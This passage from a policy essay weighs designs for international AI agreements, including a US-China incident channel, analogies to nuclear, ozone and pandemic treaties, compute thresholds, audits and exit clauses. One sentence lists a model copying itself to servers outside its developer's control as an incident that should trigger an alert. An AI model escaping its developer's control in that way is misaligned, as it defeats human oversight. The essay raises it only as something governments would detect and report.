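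Both governments have confirmed the channel and the dialogue. The reports of the guardrails and the military understanding come from Trump and Bessent, while the Chinese account of the meeting supported human control but described no mechanism. Bessent gave two versions of the military understanding in the interview that AsiaOne carried. One requires humans to be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other requires them to be involved before any "major military operation". A drone that chose its own target would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

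Still, the two governments went from a promised dialogue to an agreed channel in four months, very fast for diplomacy. George Chen, a consultant whom Ng interviewed, said that in trade, governments may want to begin with something easy and build trust. In AI, an incident channel is the easy place to begin, because a warning about an accident doesn't change which country is ahead.

This speed limited what the two countries agreed to. Neither has to test a model or delay a release, and it isn't clear when either has to call. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the announcement didn't specify which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. As of 17 November, public statements also left unclear who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due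 in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Even when a hotline exists, one side may not answer it. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The AI channel could fail in the same way if an alert sounds like an accusation, and Bessent has already complained of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. It would help to have an agreed list of events that trigger an alert without assigning blame, such as a model copying itself to servers outside its developer's control or the theft of a model's files. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. If the two governments haven't agreed on a list and held a drill by the end of 2027, the channel has probably failed.

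Other countries have a fair objection to this. Liu, of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wrote after the May summit that the world had reason to worry about "a bilateral bargain over their heads" (Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*). Liu was writing about relations between the two powers in general, but the worry applies to AI too. Suppose thieves steal an American model and use it to break into banks. The United States might warn China, but the public terms don't require either country to warn Kenya. The two powers could also pick guardrails that suit their own companies and then present them as the world standard.

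A duty to pass alerts on to any country at risk would be an easy way to deal with the first problem. The second is harder because each additional government slows the talks. A workable compromise might be to let the two powers write rules for themselves, while any rule that binds other countries would need those countries' votes.

### Trade limits, extra time and a fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which requires countries to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best evidence that a treaty can demand a lot and still attract nearly every country. Its 198 members have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it covers.

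Members stopped buying the chemicals from non-members and later stopped selling to them. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person each year got ten extra years to meet the limits. In 1990 the members also agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the added costs of poorer ones. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after holding out for such help. Scholars often credit the trade limits with bringing in South Korea, which exported cars and electronics to members. These terms were all introduced within a few years of each other, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. But the cases of China and India fit the finding by Bernauer and colleagues that treaties with assistance attract more members.

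The extra time made the agreement somewhat less strict, since developing countries could use more of the chemicals for years while others cut back. Air measurements could reveal failures to comply. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the rise to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

Most of the conditions that helped the Montreal Protocol succeed don't hold for AI. Chemical companies could make substitutes, so countries that gave up CFCs could keep their refrigerators. A government that gives up the strongest AI models has to use weaker ones, which may be fine for a tax office but not for an army whose rival kept the strongest. Air monitoring stations can detect CFC emissions, but they can't detect a secret training run. The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply.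 Many generations of AI models would appear in that time, so an AI treaty could offer perhaps one or two extra years. AI companies also have far more money at stake than CFC makers did.

The trade limits would also work only if members controlled something outsiders wanted, which is true of the most advanced chips but much less true of models.

The fund carries over best to an AI framework. A poorer member would spend mostly on staff, testing equipment and a regulator, and these costs would be small for a rich sponsor. An assessor could detect failure by checking whether donors had paid what they promised by the date poorer members' duties began.

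### Peaceful technology in return for restraint

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five countries kept their nuclear weapons and promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they kept the right to use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, with help from countries that already had it.

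*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) counts 190 members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed it, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but today only nine do. The treaty isn't the only reason, since American alliances gave countries such as Japan and West Germany another reason not to build a bomb.

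Many members complain that the five nuclear powers did not keep their side of the bargain. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but all five still have nuclear weapons. In 2017 governments that had lost patience wrote a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons altogether. Finke counts 95 signatories, none of which has nuclear weapons.

Exporters also weakened the bargain. In 2008 the main suppliers of nuclear technology exempted India from their rule that buyers must accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities, so India could buy the technology without joining the treaty or giving up its weapons. If a sponsor sold its best chips to a favoured non-member, members would likewise have reason to doubt that joining was worthwhile.

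Under an AI version of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries might promise not to train frontier models without strict safeguards, while the major powers would offer access to theirs and accept limits of their own. Compliance would be harder to check than it is for nuclear weapons. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, yet they missed much of Iraq's secret weapons programme until after the 1991 war, even though Iraq had joined the treaty. AI is harder to inspect because the same model can plan a hospital's shifts and look for flaws in a bank's software, and somebody can copy its files in minutes. Most countries also didn't have to give up an export industry when they renounced nuclear weapons, whereas a promise to stay away from frontier AI could mean giving up a very profitable one.

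If the United States and China kept racing, other countries would complain about broken promises much sooner than they did with nuclear weapons. Negotiators could set deadlines for the major powers' limits and let other members suspend their own limits if a deadline was missed. But then one broken promise by the United States or China could release every member from its limits. An early sign of failure would be members refusing inspections and citing the major powers' conduct. A later sign would be a rival treaty among disappointed countries, like the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons.

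### Guaranteed shares in return for cooperation

In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with the World Health Organization because it feared that companies would use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. Governments responded in 2011 with an influenza framework under which manufacturers sign contracts promising part of their production in a future pandemic.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement extends the idea to other diseases. Countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences. Participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their vaccines, tests and treatments available to the WHO during a pandemic, including at least 10% as a donation. In May 2025 governments backed the text by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions.

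But governments postponed the hardest part of the bargain, the exchange itself, by leaving it to an annex that negotiators were due to bring to the World Health Assembly in May 2026. No country can sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and the agreement takes effect only after 60 ratifications. Even on that schedule, it could not have produced results by late 2026. Anyone who cites it as a model for AI should therefore check the annex's progress and treat the 124 votes only as endorsements.

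In an AI agreement, countries might report incidents, supply minerals or host data centres in return for a guaranteed number of computing hours. Delivery would be easy to check, because computing hours are as easy to count as vaccine doses. But some countries would have less bargaining power than they do in a vaccine agreement. A country with a new virus has something that vaccine makers badly need and may not find elsewhere, while an AI developer that can't get data from Senegal can usually manage without it. Kazakhstan's minerals give it more bargaining power.

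Negotiations can also be slow, as in the pandemic talks, which took more than three years to reach the annex. And a company would have to hand over capacity just when other customers would pay the most for it, the problem that held up COVAX's vaccines. The share should therefore be set in a contract with the cloud provider, signed and paid for before any shortage. Governments could attract more companies by making participation voluntary, but then the guarantee would cover only capacity from companies that volunteer. The main measure of success should be the number of hours that poorer members receive in the first three months of a shortage.

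### Certifying countries

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. To get a certificate, a country would need laws that met an agreed safety standard and a regulator that enforced them. Members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them chips. Civil aviation works somewhat similarly. A UN agency audits national aviation authorities, and the United States stops airlines from adding American routes if their home country's oversight is too weak.

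This appeals to governments for two reasons. A government's own officials deal with its companies, so foreign inspectors don't have to visit every company. And an uncertified country loses trade, which gives it a self-interested reason to join.

Customs officers would struggle to enforce it, though, because they couldn't easily tell whether somebody had used an uncertified model to design a shirt. The Montreal Protocol's members considered a similar ban on goods that outsiders had made with ozone-damaging chemicals but that no longer contained any, and decided that it wasn't feasible. An AI scheme would do better to begin with chips and cloud services, which sellers can identify.

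The threat also has to be believable. If China or the United States lacked a certificate, few countries could afford to stop buying their goods. The organisation would then face great pressure to certify both whatever they did, and the standard would sink to what they already practised. The scheme has failed if it never refuses a large country, or if members go on trading with one that it has refused. Worse, the United States and China could each set up a certificate and force other countries to choose between them.

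### A treaty that pauses only the models that fail

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals of this kind and proposes a conditional AI safety treaty. Developers that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to accept audits of the model, their security and their management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable; otherwise, the developer could continue. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated should find this easier to accept than a ban, because it would expect its companies to pass the audits.

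The amount of computing power decides which countries have real duties. Researchers count the calculations used in training, and the proposals in the review set very different limits:

| Proposal | Calculations in training | What happens above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 | International regulation |
| Trager and colleagues | 10^24 | National rules under an international certificate |
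| PauseAI, a campaign group | 10^25 | Development needs approval |
| Bilge | 2.5 × 10^25 | A complete ban, after lower limits with lighter rules |

Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download and which the testing network examined in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 calculations to train. That is more than every limit in the table, including the one for a complete ban. A limit written into a treaty goes out of date quickly. Better training methods let developers reach a dangerous ability with less computing power, which is a reason to lower the limit. But ordinary models keep getting bigger, so a low limit would soon cover many harmless models and put duties on countries that had expected none. Miotti and Wasil want members to review the limit at least once a year, while Heim and Koessler suggest doing so as often as every couple of months. Parliaments could not ratify changes at that pace, so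 members would have to let a council make them.

The audits offer less assurance than the word suggests. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations can't yet certify that a system is safe, so it matters who has to prove what. Righetti would have testers show convincingly that a model is dangerous. They might, for example, run a randomised trial of whether it helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil would instead have developers show that their models are safe. More governments would probably accept Righetti's rule because it would stop fewer models, but a dangerous model could go ahead while the testers were still gathering proof.

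The power to pause makes this treaty deep, but it is also the term most likely to keep out the United States, which objects even to UN bodies that can't make rules. China was not a founding member of the testing network and would want a place in it before joining the treaty. A milder version would let the institutes publish an adverse finding and give the developer's government 30 days to act on it or explain why it hadn't. Governments could ignore the findings, but everyone would see them do it. Repeated explanations without action, or a serious accident with a model that had passed, would be signs of failure.

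### Letting members leave

Some governments will join an agreement only if they can leave it. Finke's paper is about an agreement between China and the members of NATO to limit the computing power used in training. It recommends that the limit last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could also leave early, with four months' notice, because of "extraordinary events".

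Finke's survey of older treaties gives a mixed picture of such clauses.

| Treaty | How a member could leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years' notice after a minimum term, without giving a reason | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Three months' notice because of extraordinary events | Many members don't accept that North Korea left lawfully |
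| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months' notice because of extraordinary events | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Three months' notice because of extraordinary events | Nobody left, but Russia's president later admitted violations |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | One year's notice, after the first three years | The United States left, rejoined and gave notice again |

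(Finke puts the notice period in the Non-Proliferation Treaty at six months, but Article X of the treaty sets three.)

The Biological Weapons Convention is the most worrying case. A government that wants to cheat may prefer to stay a member, so a lack of withdrawals doesn't necessarily mean that every member is complying.

Finke chose a four-month notice period because the fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build. If an outsider bought enough chips to reach the limit, members would have time to leave and stay ahead of it. The period makes less sense when a member leaves for its own advantage, because a country that already has the data centres could start a larger training run on the day its notice ended, and the others would have had only four months to prepare. A longer period would protect them better but would deter a leader who worries about outsiders. The treaty could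 require four months' notice if a non-member trains a model above the limit, and twelve months' in any other case.

The five-year term also has a weakness. The limit ends if the members can't agree on the next step and don't all vote for an extension, so a government that wants it to end only has to keep disagreeing. Finke suggests that the next phase could begin if only some of the members agree, which would help. Companies that expect the limit to end might also prepare to exceed it as soon as it does. A clear warning would be if, in the fourth year, they were building data centres far larger than the limit allows anyone to use.

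An exit clause may reduce an agreement's depth less than it appears to, because the governments whose membership matters most could simply break the agreement. Leaving the clause out would look tougher, since under the general law of treaties a member could then leave only if every party consented, the parties had meant to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implied a right to withdraw.

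### Votes, starting dates and rival groups

If members of the Montreal Protocol can't reach consensus, they can tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. The change then binds every member. An AI treaty could adapt this rule by requiring a majority of the countries with frontier developers and a majority of those without. If only two countries had such developers, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto. The United States and China would be unlikely to join without one. To limit what a veto could block, the treaty could apply this rule only to duties on developers and decide budgets and appointments by ordinary votes. If one country blocked every new safety test, that would show the veto was too large a concession.

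Treaties also need a rule for when they take effect. The Montreal Protocol required eleven countries that together used at least two-thirds of the chemicals to join. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named countries, and thirty years later it still isn't in force. For AI, the threshold could be a share of the world's computing power. China has about 15%, so other countries could meet a threshold of 80% without it, but anything above 85% would require both China and the United States. Neither would then be bound by the limits without the other, but either could keep them from ever taking effect. Negotiators could reduce that risk by letting alerts, training and the fund begin earlier with fewer members.

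A framework can also phase in duties, for example by requiring incident reports in the first year and outside tests in the third. This gives new regulators time to hire people, but it also gives governments time to change their minds. Each duty should therefore take effect automatically on its set date unless members vote to delay it, and a second delay of the same duty would be a bad sign.

Finally, a framework can leave its members free to join rival groups, as WAICO's founding agreement does. The State Department's draft letter to the signatories of its AI opportunity statement took the opposite approach. This freedom attracts governments that are hedging, including much of Southeast Asia. But the sponsor then has to limit sensitive material to a smaller group, because anything it tells a member might reach a rival. The arrangement breaks down if two groups set incompatible requirements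 and members quietly ignore both.

### A set of draft terms

The US government would probably refuse outside tests at present, so these terms let the alerts and the fund begin without those tests. The numbers are starting points for negotiators.

| Draft term | Reason |
|---|---|
| The United States and China alert each other to serious AI incidents from an agreed list, and warn any other country at risk within 24 hours | The two can start at once, and other countries get the warnings too |
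| Incident reporting, training and the fund begin after 20 ratifications; limits on frontier training begin when members have more than 85% of computing power | Useful work doesn't have to wait for the major powers, and neither major power has to hold back alone |
| Developers above a limit that members review every six months accept outside tests; after an adverse finding, the home government acts within 30 days or publishes its reasons | Governments keep the decision, but can't hide a refusal to act |
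| Richer members pay poorer members' costs, and a poorer member's duties begin only once the money has arrived | Late money weakened COVAX, and assistance helped to bring China and India into the Montreal Protocol |
| Cloud providers reserve computing hours for poorer members under contracts signed in advance | A promise made during a shortage comes too late |
| Members restrict sales of advanced chips and cloud services to countries that refuse the tests, and leave other trade alone | Sellers can identify these products, and a wider ban would not be believable |
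| Members may join rival groups, and tests done there count if they meet the same standard | Governments don't have to choose a side to be safe |
| New duties on developers need a majority of the countries with frontier developers and a majority of those without | Neither group can impose costs on the other |
| The training limits come up for renewal after five years; leaving takes twelve months' notice, or four if a non-member trains a model above the limit | A cautious government can risk joining, and the others have time to respond if it leaves |
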